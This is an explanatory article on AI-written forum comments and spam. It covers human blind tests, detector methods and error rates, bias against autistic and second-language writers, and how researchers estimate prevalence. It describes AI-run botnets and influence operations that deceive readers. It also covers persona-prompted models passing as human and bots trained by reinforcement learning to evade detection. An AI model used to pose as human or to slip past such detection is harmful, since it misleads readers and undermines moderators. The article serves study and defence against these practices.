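Archive of Our Own is a volunteer-run website for fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters. Writers there value readers' comments, and spammers have been exploiting this since April 2024. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* describes how Rose Ding posted a short story for a favourite character's birthday after a year away from the site. The first comment claimed that "the last few chapters" showed Ding was no longer passionate about the story. Ding was upset enough to consider deleting the account, then shared the comment on the social platform RedNote and found that other writers had received the same message.

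Some of the spam accuses writers of using AI. According to Columbia News Service, many of these accusations are almost certainly AI-generated, and the messages often promote AI essay editors or AI-detection services. An accusation on the site may therefore be a sales technique rather than a reader's honest opinion, and a count of accusations would include both.

The evidence that AI wrote the comments is weaker than the evidence that they are spam. Generic wording and identical messages show that someone is posting in bulk, but a spammer could do that with one handwritten template. However, Qiao Chu, secretary of the non-profit organisation that runs the site, said that AI use had contributed to an increase in spam. Rebecca Tushnet, one of the organisation's founders, estimated that a scam comment now has a one in one hundred chance of getting through. Neither gave a total, so the scale is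 unknown.

The site's defences also produce false positives. The site lowered the limit on how quickly people can comment, especially without an account, and added new filters. One user then complained of being blocked while trying to comment on their own work.

### Careless operators and careful ones

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts, known as fox8, that used ChatGPT to write posts. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, used stolen images, and replied to and retweeted one another. Some of them exposed the network by posting messages in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI language model.

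An operator who deleted such messages before posting would have escaped this search. Yang and Menczer also found that the best AI-text detectors then available could not tell these accounts from human ones, although the accounts' coordinated behaviour did set them apart. Counts of exposed networks therefore leave out an unknown number of more careful ones. Similarly, the writers could find the inserted posts on PhysicsForums only because whoever added them had left the sequential numbers in place.

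An influence operation can go unnoticed by readers and still have little effect. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian influence campaign, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention. OpenAI could catch the operators because they used its own product, so the campaign may not be typical of those that run models on their own computers.

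## Blind tests of whether readers can spot AI comments

Nobody publicly questioned the Zurich comments, and the PhysicsForums members who noticed an impossible date blamed the database. But nobody had asked these readers to look for AI. In a blind test, researchers show people texts without saying who or what wrote them, ask which ones a machine wrote, and count the right answers.

### The Collective Turing Test

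Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, tested whole group discussions instead of single comments. They took 16 Reddit posts from December 2023, on subjects from food to health, and copied the first 20 comments under each. They then had a language model write new comments, keeping the original pattern of who replied to whom. For each comment, they gave a fresh copy of the model the post and the replies generated so far, and asked for a reply of about the original length. They told the model to behave like a Reddit user but gave it no biography or sample comments. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and chose posts too recent to be in either model's training data.

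In May 2025, 251 paid participants looked at images laid out like Reddit pages. Each image showed a post with two discussions side by side, one real and one generated, under the same usernames and profile pictures. The discussions had between one and 16 comments. Participants knew that exactly one discussion was human and had to pick it for each of six posts. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, 1,205 choices by 203 participants remained.

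Participants correctly picked the human discussion 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%). The researchers suggest this is because OpenAI tunes GPT-4o to be a polished assistant, while Llama 3 probably learned from more social media text. Discussion length made little difference. Participants did best with eight comments, the only length at which their results differed significantly from those for one comment. They fell back to near chance with 16, perhaps because they got tired.

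When participants mistook the AI discussion for the human one, they also mistook the human discussion for AI. This happened in 34% of the comparisons with GPT-4o and 44% of those with Llama 3. A forum reader has a harder task, with only one thread, nothing to compare it with, and no guarantee that half of what they read is AI-generated.

People who are forced to choose will also give an answer when there is no right one. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with access to a chatbot and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. Then 251 judges saw pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used the same chatbot. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Since only 21 people wrote the pieces, a few convincing ones may explain that small preference, and it does not measure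 how well the judges recognised human writing.

Bouleimen and colleagues note that 39% exceeds 30%, the error rate traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. But Alan Turing's 1950 proposal had a questioner talk to the machine, whereas their participants only read finished threads. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a test closer to Turing's. Participants chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a humanlike persona. According to UC San Diego, the models did much worse without a persona. The Collective Turing Test used none, so 39% may be lower than the rate a careful operator could achieve.

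### Why one score is not enough

*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested readers on past discussions between people and bots. The bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now long out of date. The people and bots had all played assigned personas. A new group of 1,095 participants read the first five replies in each of two threads and clicked on those they thought came from bots. They judged 42% of the replies correctly.

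That sounds worse than tossing a coin, but the figure depends heavily on the mix of human and bot replies. Bots wrote 85% of the replies in the full collection the threads came from. If the threads in the survey had a similar mix, a participant who marked every reply as a bot's would have scored about 85%, and one who marked none would have scored about 15%. Participants tended to judge replies human, which lowers scores when most replies come from bots. Other figures do look like guesswork. Only 54 participants got all five replies right in one of their two threads, compared with about 66 expected from random guessing.

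The same tendency would produce high accuracy on most forums. In the hypothetical forum from earlier, where 5% of comments are AI-generated, a judge who calls everything human is right 95% of the time, accusing nobody but missing every bot. A judge who calls everything AI catches every bot but accuses every person. Both judges score 50% in a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, so a study has to report both sensitivity and the false positive rate to tell them apart.

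| Judges and texts | AI texts recognised | Human texts called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bouleimen and colleagues, GPT-4o discussions | 66% | 34% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues, Llama 3 discussions | 56% | 44% |
| Surfshark, comments, 1,722 players | 40% | not reported |

The last row comes from a game that Surfshark ran in 2026 with design students from Malmö University. Surfshark sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about bots. Lrytas' *Žmonės nepastebi 60 proc. DI botų socialiniuose tinkluose* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, reports that people recognise only 40% of bot comments on social media. Without a false positive rate, this figure is weak evidence of skill, because a player who flagged 40% of all comments at random would also catch about 40% of the bots.

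An earlier round of the game, with 710 visitors to a design exhibition in Milan, is more informative. Players had 120 seconds to find ten bot comments in a simulated comment section. They found 58% of them, and 66% of the comments they flagged were by bots, so about a third of the flagged comments were written by people. Surfshark calls the 66% figure "accuracy", but it is precision. Precision was 76% in a discussion about data centres and 61% in one about women's rights. Surfshark concludes that emotional subjects make people worse judges, but the comments on those subjects may have been harder to tell apart.

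Players had limited time, and a bot comment they never reached presumably counted as missed, so the detection rate partly measures reading speed. The drop from 58% to 40% between rounds could also be due to a different set of players. Neither number is a good estimate of what share of bots people notice on a real site.

Players in the larger sample caught 50.2% of hostile bots and 38% of friendly ones. Surfshark warns that friendly bots are therefore more dangerous. That may be true, but players may also have been more likely to flag any hostile comment, even one written by a person, and the published figures cannot rule this out.

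### The cues that readers name

After the Collective Turing Test, participants described in their own words how they had recognised the AI discussions. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. More than four in five of these answers mentioned style. People described the AI comments as too formal, polished or robotic, and said they lacked the sarcasm, slang and typing errors expected on Reddit. About one in seven mentioned excessive politeness. The most common cue appeared in 49.1% of answers, but the paper identifies it as tone in the text and as formality in the table.

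Nearly half of the answers mentioned content. Participants said that the AI commenters agreed with one another too readily (19.3% of answers), explained too much (15.8%) or seemed generic and without real opinions (12.3%). The researchers connect this last complaint with a lack of personal stories. Some participants also said that the AI comments were longer, although the models had followed the word counts of the human ones. The unnecessary explanation may have made them feel longer.

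Most of these 58 people could have been lucky rather than good judges. If all 203 participants had had a 61% chance of getting each pair right, about 50 would still have got at least five out of six. The group's answers may therefore describe common beliefs about AI writing as much as the features that distinguish it.

The cues also depend on how someone instructs the model. The Zurich accounts claimed personal experience in nearly two-thirds of their comments, so a reader who trusted personal stories would have trusted them. Surfshark's players caught more than 60% of the bots that used many emojis but only 35% of those that wrote more naturally, and an operator can tell the model to leave emojis out.

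Formality and politeness can also lead readers to accuse the wrong people. Jenny Campbell told WHYY that the comment that first drew an accusation followed a formula learned for counselling, which starts with an affirmation, works through the problem, and ends with another affirmation. A chatbot might well structure its reply to the same question the same way.

Participants in the 2024 survey by Radivojevic and colleagues said they felt less comfortable reading replies they had marked as bots. The researchers relate this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about something almost human. But participants rated their comfort after deciding which replies were bots, so that decision may have caused the unease. The result is weak evidence that readers can sense AI without being able to identify it.

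Particular words can help readers spot AI text for a while. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, compared human writing with models' continuations of it and found that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. Reinhart told WHYY that some of these patterns had already shrunk or disappeared in later versions, and that nobody can test the style of every new model.

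### People who use chatbots for writing

Most early studies found that people could barely tell AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several, including six experiments with 4,600 participants who judged short self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. Training raised accuracy only slightly, to about 55% in one study. Stanford HAI reports that in work by Jeff Hancock's team, people did equally badly with texts from dating, professional and hospitality sites because they relied on flawed rules of thumb.

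Regular use of chatbots for writing seems to make a much larger difference to how well people spot AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by a model given the same headlines. Four of the first five freelancers rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing. They recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and called about 52% of the human ones AI, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other freelancer edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes.

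The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience. On the same articles, the five experts caught 92.7% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. They then judged four more batches, which included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, paraphrased articles, and articles by a model told to avoid the clues the experts had listed. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

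The experts and the inexperienced judges both looked at vocabulary and sentence structure, but the experts knew which words models overuse. The inexperienced judges treated any rare or fancy word as a sign of AI, and they also suspected anything with a neutral tone. They thought people write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

The majority vote hides large differences between the experts. One recognised only 16.7% of the articles by o1-Pro and none of those in the last batch, mainly because these contained slang and contractions, which this expert took as signs of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Across all five batches, individual experts caught on average about 87% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. If 5% of the comments on a forum were AI-generated, only about 45% of the comments flagged by a reader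 with those rates would be AI.

Accuracy is likely to be lower on forum comments, and Russell and colleagues say they can't make claims about social media posts. A two-sentence comment has less room for overused words and no formulaic conclusion, and the experts often relied on invented quotations, which comments seldom contain. The human articles had also been professionally edited, while people on forums write in all sorts of ways, including in a second language. The experts earned $2 for each text and had to write a paragraph explaining every decision, so they gave each text far more attention than a comment usually gets. A forum can sometimes have several experienced people check a suspicious text, as Wikipedia's editors do.

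For The Collective Turing Test, Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI assistants, but the paper doesn't report their answers. The available evidence on comments is about other kinds of experience. In Surfshark's first round, people who mainly used Reddit or X found 68% of the bots, while people who mainly used Facebook found 47%. Younger players also did better, so age may explain part of the difference.

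La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from an experimental social network where people tried to spot bots over five days. A learning algorithm adjusted the behaviour of the network's 80 bots to avoid detection. Of 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part, reporting suspected bots each day without finding out whether they were right. La Gatta and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines sensitivity and precision into a number from 0 to 1. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and other participants 0.153, perhaps because native speakers knew more about the American political topics that the bots promoted.

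The subgroup figures in this study may be unreliable because they cannot all be simple averages over the same 86 people. The 72 people with a master's degree or higher scored only 0.068, while the 65 men scored 0.454 and the 21 women 0.435.

### Tests from 2026 and readers who are not looking

Tests with human judges don't keep up with new models. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were already old when the Collective Turing Test appeared in November 2025, so its finding that Llama 3 is harder to spot than GPT-4o is mostly of historical interest, as is the 42% figure from the 2024 survey. Jones and Bergen's result also shows that readers no longer have even a small advantage, at least when the model has a persona and can chat.

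In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news text from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of six models. This matches the results for inexperienced judges in Russell and colleagues' study. It does not contradict the results for experts, because it is an average over all participants, most of whom judged only a couple of texts.

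An online game described on HN Showcase in March 2026 tests readers on material closer to forum comments. Players see a human post and an AI post and pick the AI one. The 16,000 human posts date from before 2022 and come from Reddit, Hacker News and the review site Yelp. Six Anthropic and OpenAI models wrote the AI versions at matching lengths, without instructions to disguise their style. The game's creator reports that Reddit posts are easy to tell apart because people there write too casually for the models to imitate, and that Hacker News posts are much harder. These are early impressions without published error rates, but they suggest that readers' success depends on how people on a forum normally write.

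Current models can also judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested several, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored far higher than the weakest model.

All the human judges in these tests knew that they might be reading AI text. An article from the University of Michigan describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology by email. One group was not told who or what had written the messages, and most people in it did not consider AI, including those who used it for their own writing. People may be more suspicious of strangers on a forum than of an apology. But if the same holds in a comment thread, readers who could spot an AI comment in a test will usually miss it because they won't think about whether AI wrote it.

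## Automatic detectors and the writers they wrongly flag

A forum can run a detector over every comment, including those that no reader would question. Most detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or learn from examples of human and AI writing.

### Measuring predictability

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. Chatbots mostly choose tokens they rate as likely, and people make surprising choices more often. Perplexity is the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and low perplexity is a sign of AI writing.

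It is weak evidence by itself, because a recipe or a legal notice is predictable whoever writes it. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector published in 2024, allows for this by comparing each word with what the model would have chosen in the same place. Suppose a comment contains "I left my keys on the trampoline". After the first six words, the model might give "table" a probability of 40% and "trampoline" 0.01%. The program records the logarithm of the probability of "trampoline". It also calculates what that logarithm would be on average if the model picked the word itself. It repeats this for every word, always giving the model the person's own preceding words, and adds up the results:

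score = (L − M) / S

Here L is the total for the actual text, M is the average total for the model's own picks, and S is how much that total typically varies (its standard deviation). A high score means that the words were predictable compared with the model's own picks for that passage, and the program flags scores above a threshold. An older program, DetectGPT, made a similar comparison by altering the whole passage many times. A third program, Binoculars, compares the text's perplexity with the perplexity expected from a second, similar model's predictions.

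These methods need no examples of AI writing, so in principle they can work on a new model straight away. But plain, careful human prose can be predictable too.

### Learning from examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from many texts labelled as human or AI. It gives each text a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce its errors without anyone specifying which features to look for.

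Emi and Spero (2024), of the detection company Pangram, describe "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors", a way to reduce false positives. The developers run a partly trained classifier over a large collection of human writing and pick out the texts it wrongly flags. For each one, they have a language model write a counterpart on the same subject. They add both texts to the training data, correctly labelled, and train the classifier again. Because the paired texts share a subject, the classifier cannot separate them by topic and must find some other difference. Pangram scores a long document in segments and combines the scores into one verdict (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025).

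GPTZero, another commercial detector, is harder to classify because its full method is proprietary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested it in 2026, says it relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text, but outsiders cannot check how much each measure contributes.

### Moving the threshold

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. One detector was Originality.ai, a commercial classifier that scores texts from 0 to 1. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the share of human passages it wrongly flagged from 0.27% to 0.11%, or about three fewer passages. It also increased the share of Claude Opus 4 passages the detector missed from 30% to 42%, or about 250 more passages.

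Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate, then setting each detector's threshold to meet it and comparing how much AI text each one misses. Setting the threshold requires a sample of human writing, and the result may not hold for other kinds of writing.

### Short comments, edited text and new models

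Length is the biggest problem on forums. A predictability score is roughly an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more by chance, so more human texts end up above a fixed threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for the effect. If a threshold was set on texts of n₀ tokens, its false positive rate on texts of n tokens is

1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

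where z is the distance from the average human score to the threshold, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a false positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. On texts a quarter as long, that distance shrinks by half and the rate rises to 12%.

They then tested Binoculars on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts that were 200 tokens long (very roughly 150 words). They also reset the threshold for each text length to keep false positives at 5%, and counted how many AI texts the detector still caught.

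| Tokens | Human texts flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | AI texts caught, threshold reset at each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Resetting the threshold protects human writers, but the detector then catches little AI text. At a length of ten tokens, it is only about twice as likely to flag an AI text as a human one, so on a forum where 5% of comments are AI-generated, nine in ten flags would be wrong.

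The formula assumes that the average human score does not change with length. This holds for Binoculars but not for a simpler detector based on log-likelihood, which rates short texts as more surprising. With its threshold set for 200-token texts, the simpler detector flagged only 1% of ten-token human texts. With the threshold reset to give 5% false positives, it caught 3.7% of ten-token AI texts, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return "not enough text" when it cannot catch a reasonable share of AI writing at that length.

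Classifiers do worse on short texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a classifier wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, while those it correctly cleared averaged 421.

Human text edited by a model is hard to classify because researchers disagree about how to label it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) pooled 24 collections of documents and counted any human text that a model had reworded as AI prose. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain level, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly classified 96.5% of fully AI-generated texts but only 81% of human texts that a model had reworded.

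Detectors often label such text "mixed", and how a moderator treats that label matters a great deal. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and also accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

New models are mainly a problem for classifiers, which learn from the models available when developers train them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that a free version of Pangram's classifier detected 90% of fully AI-generated English text, but about 73% when test data from the same collection as its training data was left out. Companies can keep up by retraining. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught every text from models newer than those in the standard benchmark. Detectors also miss more AI text when someone deliberately disguises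 it.

### Independent tests and the one-in-10,000 claim

Jabarian and Imas published error rates for texts of different lengths. The ranges below cover the genres and, for missed AI text, also the four AI models.

| Human passages, average length | Pangram: human flagged | Pangram: AI missed | GPTZero: human flagged | GPTZero: AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés, 790–970 words | 0% | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% |
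| Blogs and news, 200–460 words | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Product and restaurant reviews, 80–130 words | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% |

These figures flatter both detectors a little, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages.

They also tested passages under 50 words separately, including 160 written by people. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai did not score some of these passages. Pangram's 2.5% probably comes from an unusually low threshold, since the best threshold for restaurant reviews in the main test was only 0.002. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, including the short ones.

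Pangram's own estimate of its false positive rate is much lower. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of about 1 in 10,000 overall, 0.01% for questions and answers on social media, and 0.23% for recipes. Max Spero, the company's chief executive, gave the same overall estimate in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

Pangram has also rarely flagged human writing in outside tests on longer texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, found that version 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, wrongly flagged one of the same documents when given a simple instruction to judge who wrote them. Both systems caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

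Smaller tests have found similar results but provide weaker evidence. Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A detector that flags none of 495 texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.6%, or 1 in 165. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 for short comments would require about 30,000 human comments with no flags, and the outside tests of Pangram's claim used much longer texts than most comments.

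*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared two detectors by running GPTZero on 500 recent articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI or mixed. For each of these 118 articles, either at least one detector was wrong or the two drew the line for edited text in different places. The study also used texts whose origin was known.

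Free research detectors do far worse on social media. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran several on comments longer than 50 tokens from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. On Reddit, the false positive rate ranged from 9% to 73%, depending on the detector and the community. Two had been set to flag only 1% of human text in their original test data. Dutta and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero.

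### Posts from autism forums

Autistic people have reported that readers and software mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe a professor accused of using AI to write emails and a student whose teacher made a similar accusation. The student thought a formulaic style might be the reason. Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector treats autistic writers differently, using posts from 2010 to 2024. Their manuscript appeared online in July 2026.

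The researchers could not verify who was autistic, so they used forum membership as a substitute. They chose 13 Reddit communities where autistic people discuss their lives, and 12 popular general ones with similar posts, mostly long first-person stories about mental health, social situations or embarrassing events. They kept one post per user and dropped posts under 1,000 characters. They removed a post from the general group if its author also appeared in the autism group or if it mentioned autism. Relatives had written some of the posts in the autism group, so the researchers filtered out those with phrases such as "my daughter". This left 59,947 posts.

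The detector flagged 1.9% of posts in the likely-autistic group and 1.5% in the general group. Chambers and Kelley then used a regression to adjust for post length, perplexity, word and sentence length, and whether the post dated from after the start of 2020. The odds of a flag were still 25% higher for the likely-autistic group. The detector also flagged shorter posts more often, and posts in the likely-autistic group were shorter on average.

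A second experiment removed this difference in length by using only posts of more than 300 words and cutting each to exactly 300. Of the 33,216 posts that remained, the detector flagged 1.7% in the likely-autistic group and 1.2% in the general group. After adjustment, the odds of being flagged were 50% higher for the likely-autistic group. The gap is small in absolute terms, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts, but it remained when the posts were of equal length.

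Both experiments used the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a model that nobody now uses to write forum comments. The result therefore does not show that Pangram or GPTZero has the same bias. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried another free tool, but it gave identical scores, which suggests it was running the same detector.

Jabarian and Imas got very different results from the 2019 detector. They found that it flagged 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5, the same threshold that Chambers and Kelley used. Differences in the texts alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two teams may have set up the detector or read its output differently. For example, one may have taken its score for "real" as its score for "fake".

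The cause of the gap between the two groups is also unclear. Subject matter might explain it, since people in the two sets of forums wrote about different things. Predictability does not, because perplexity was about the same in both groups or slightly higher in the likely-autistic one. The regression also treated posts as independent, although they came from only 25 communities, so one or two communities with an unusual style could have produced a gap this small. Chambers and Kelley argue that the true gap is probably larger because each group contains some people who belong in the other, which is right if autism causes the gap but not if subject matter does.

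The audit by Dutta and colleagues is another reason not to generalise from one detector. Binoculars flagged 21% of the 2019 comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter and 15% of those from a forum for Democrats. Another detector, RAIDAR, flagged a smaller share of the comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter (9%) than from the Democrats' forum (18%).

### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. Schnell recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average. All seven flagged 18 of them, and at least one flagged 89. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average false-flag rate fell to 11.6%. Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable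 a text is. People writing in a second language often use a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes their text more predictable.

Others have challenged how widely detectors disadvantage non-native writers. Jiang and colleagues built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and found no such disadvantage. They trained the detectors on the same kind of essay they tested them on, but detectors used on forum comments have seldom been trained on similar text. Turnitin, a company that sells detection software to schools, reported that its detector treated non-native writers significantly differently only on texts below its 300-word minimum. Even if that is correct, most forum comments are shorter than 300 words.

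*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a native speaker edited it. The manuscripts came from a professional editing service where one of the three researchers works. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that used only how highly a model ranked each word. Some of that range arises because the study converted the scores to a common scale and applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector.

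The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and content stay the same. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions, while the rate for a classifier called MAGE fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Whether sounding more like a native speaker helps a writer avoid being flagged therefore depends on the detector, and a writer who doesn't know which one a moderator uses can't tell whether such editing will help. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it cannot show how much extra risk non-native writers face.

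Commercial detectors may also react to formal style. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero both tended to give higher scores to texts with more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary. Part of that correlation may reflect correct detection, because language models favour such words and the sample included AI-reworded abstracts.

### One comment or a whole account

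In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether detection would remain possible. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on the AUROC of every possible detector. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

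The limit depends on TV, the distance between the two kinds of writing that sets the lowest possible error rate. A detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and can never exceed 1. Averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. Even a high AUROC may not justify accusing anyone. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89, and the best possible AUROC at that TV is 0.994.

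Sadasivan and colleagues predicted that detection would get harder as models' writing became more like people's. Their evidence was a small simulation and a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2, in which the larger models produced text closer to human writing.

The prediction has not yet come true for long, undisguised texts. Gemini 4 Carbon's 97% sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.01% means that TV was at least 0.97 for the documents in that test, which averaged 751 words. Companies train chatbots to be helpful assistants, which gives them a recognisable style rather than an average of human writing. The limit matters much more for short comments.

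Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but argued that a detector can judge several texts together. Their example was a Twitter account with many posts. If the same source wrote all of them independently, the distance between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, however small it is for one post. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one post, so halving that distance quadruples the number of posts.

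Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI comments and 40% of human ones, a total variation distance of 0.2. A verdict based on one comment is wrong 40% of the time. If a moderator goes by the majority result across 25 comments from the same account, the error rate falls to about 15%, and with 101 comments it falls to about 2%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a detector will repeatedly flag a person whose ordinary style resembles a model's. If it flags 60% of such a writer's comments, a moderator who collects 101 of them will almost certainly conclude that the account is AI. Collecting more comments reduces errors due to chance but makes this kind of error more likely. Moderators who judge whole accounts therefore need a false positive rate measured on whole accounts, including those of people with unusual styles.

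An account's history can help with this. If the owner wrote in the same style before chatbots existed, the style is not evidence of AI. Individual style seems to be recognisable even in single comments. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, without a list of candidates. This threatens anonymity, but it also suggests that a sudden change in an account's style could be detectable. New accounts have no history to compare with, and the model did much worse with users it had little information about.

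Even when an account has a long history to compare, a test of the whole account would miss one AI reply pasted among fifty the person wrote, and that reply might be too short to judge by itself.

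## Counting AI-written posts and comments

A detector too unreliable to judge a single comment can still help estimate how much AI text a whole forum contains, because researchers who know its error rates can correct the total.

### From flags to an estimate

Suppose a detector with sensitivity s and false positive rate f flags a share q of a forum's comments. If the prevalence is p, then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

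and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the detector flags 3% of comments, and f is 1% and s is 80%, the estimate is 2 ÷ 79, or about 2.5%. If the false positive rate on this forum is really 3%, the estimate is zero, because errors on human comments would account for every flag. A false positive rate of 4% would give a negative estimate, a sign that the researchers measured f on the wrong kind of writing or that their sample was too small.

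When AI text is rare, a two-point error in the false positive rate f can reduce the estimate to zero, but when it is common, errors in sensitivity matter more. If a detector with 80% sensitivity flags 42% of posts, changing f from 1% to 3% lowers the estimate only from 52% to 51%. Raising the assumed sensitivity to 95%, with f at 1%, lowers it to 44%.

Pew Research Center's data on web pages allow such a correction because they include pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, the free version of Pangram's classifier, on about 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive. It flagged 1.0–1.1% of .com pages in the 2021 and 2022 samples, and nearly all of those flags must be errors. In samples from early 2026 it flagged 9.35%. Pew reports these shares uncorrected.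 Subtracting 1.07 points for false positives and assuming a sensitivity of 73% to 90%, the classifier's range on fully AI-generated English text, puts the AI-written share between 9% and 12%. The false positives and the missed AI text roughly cancel out here, but they may not elsewhere.

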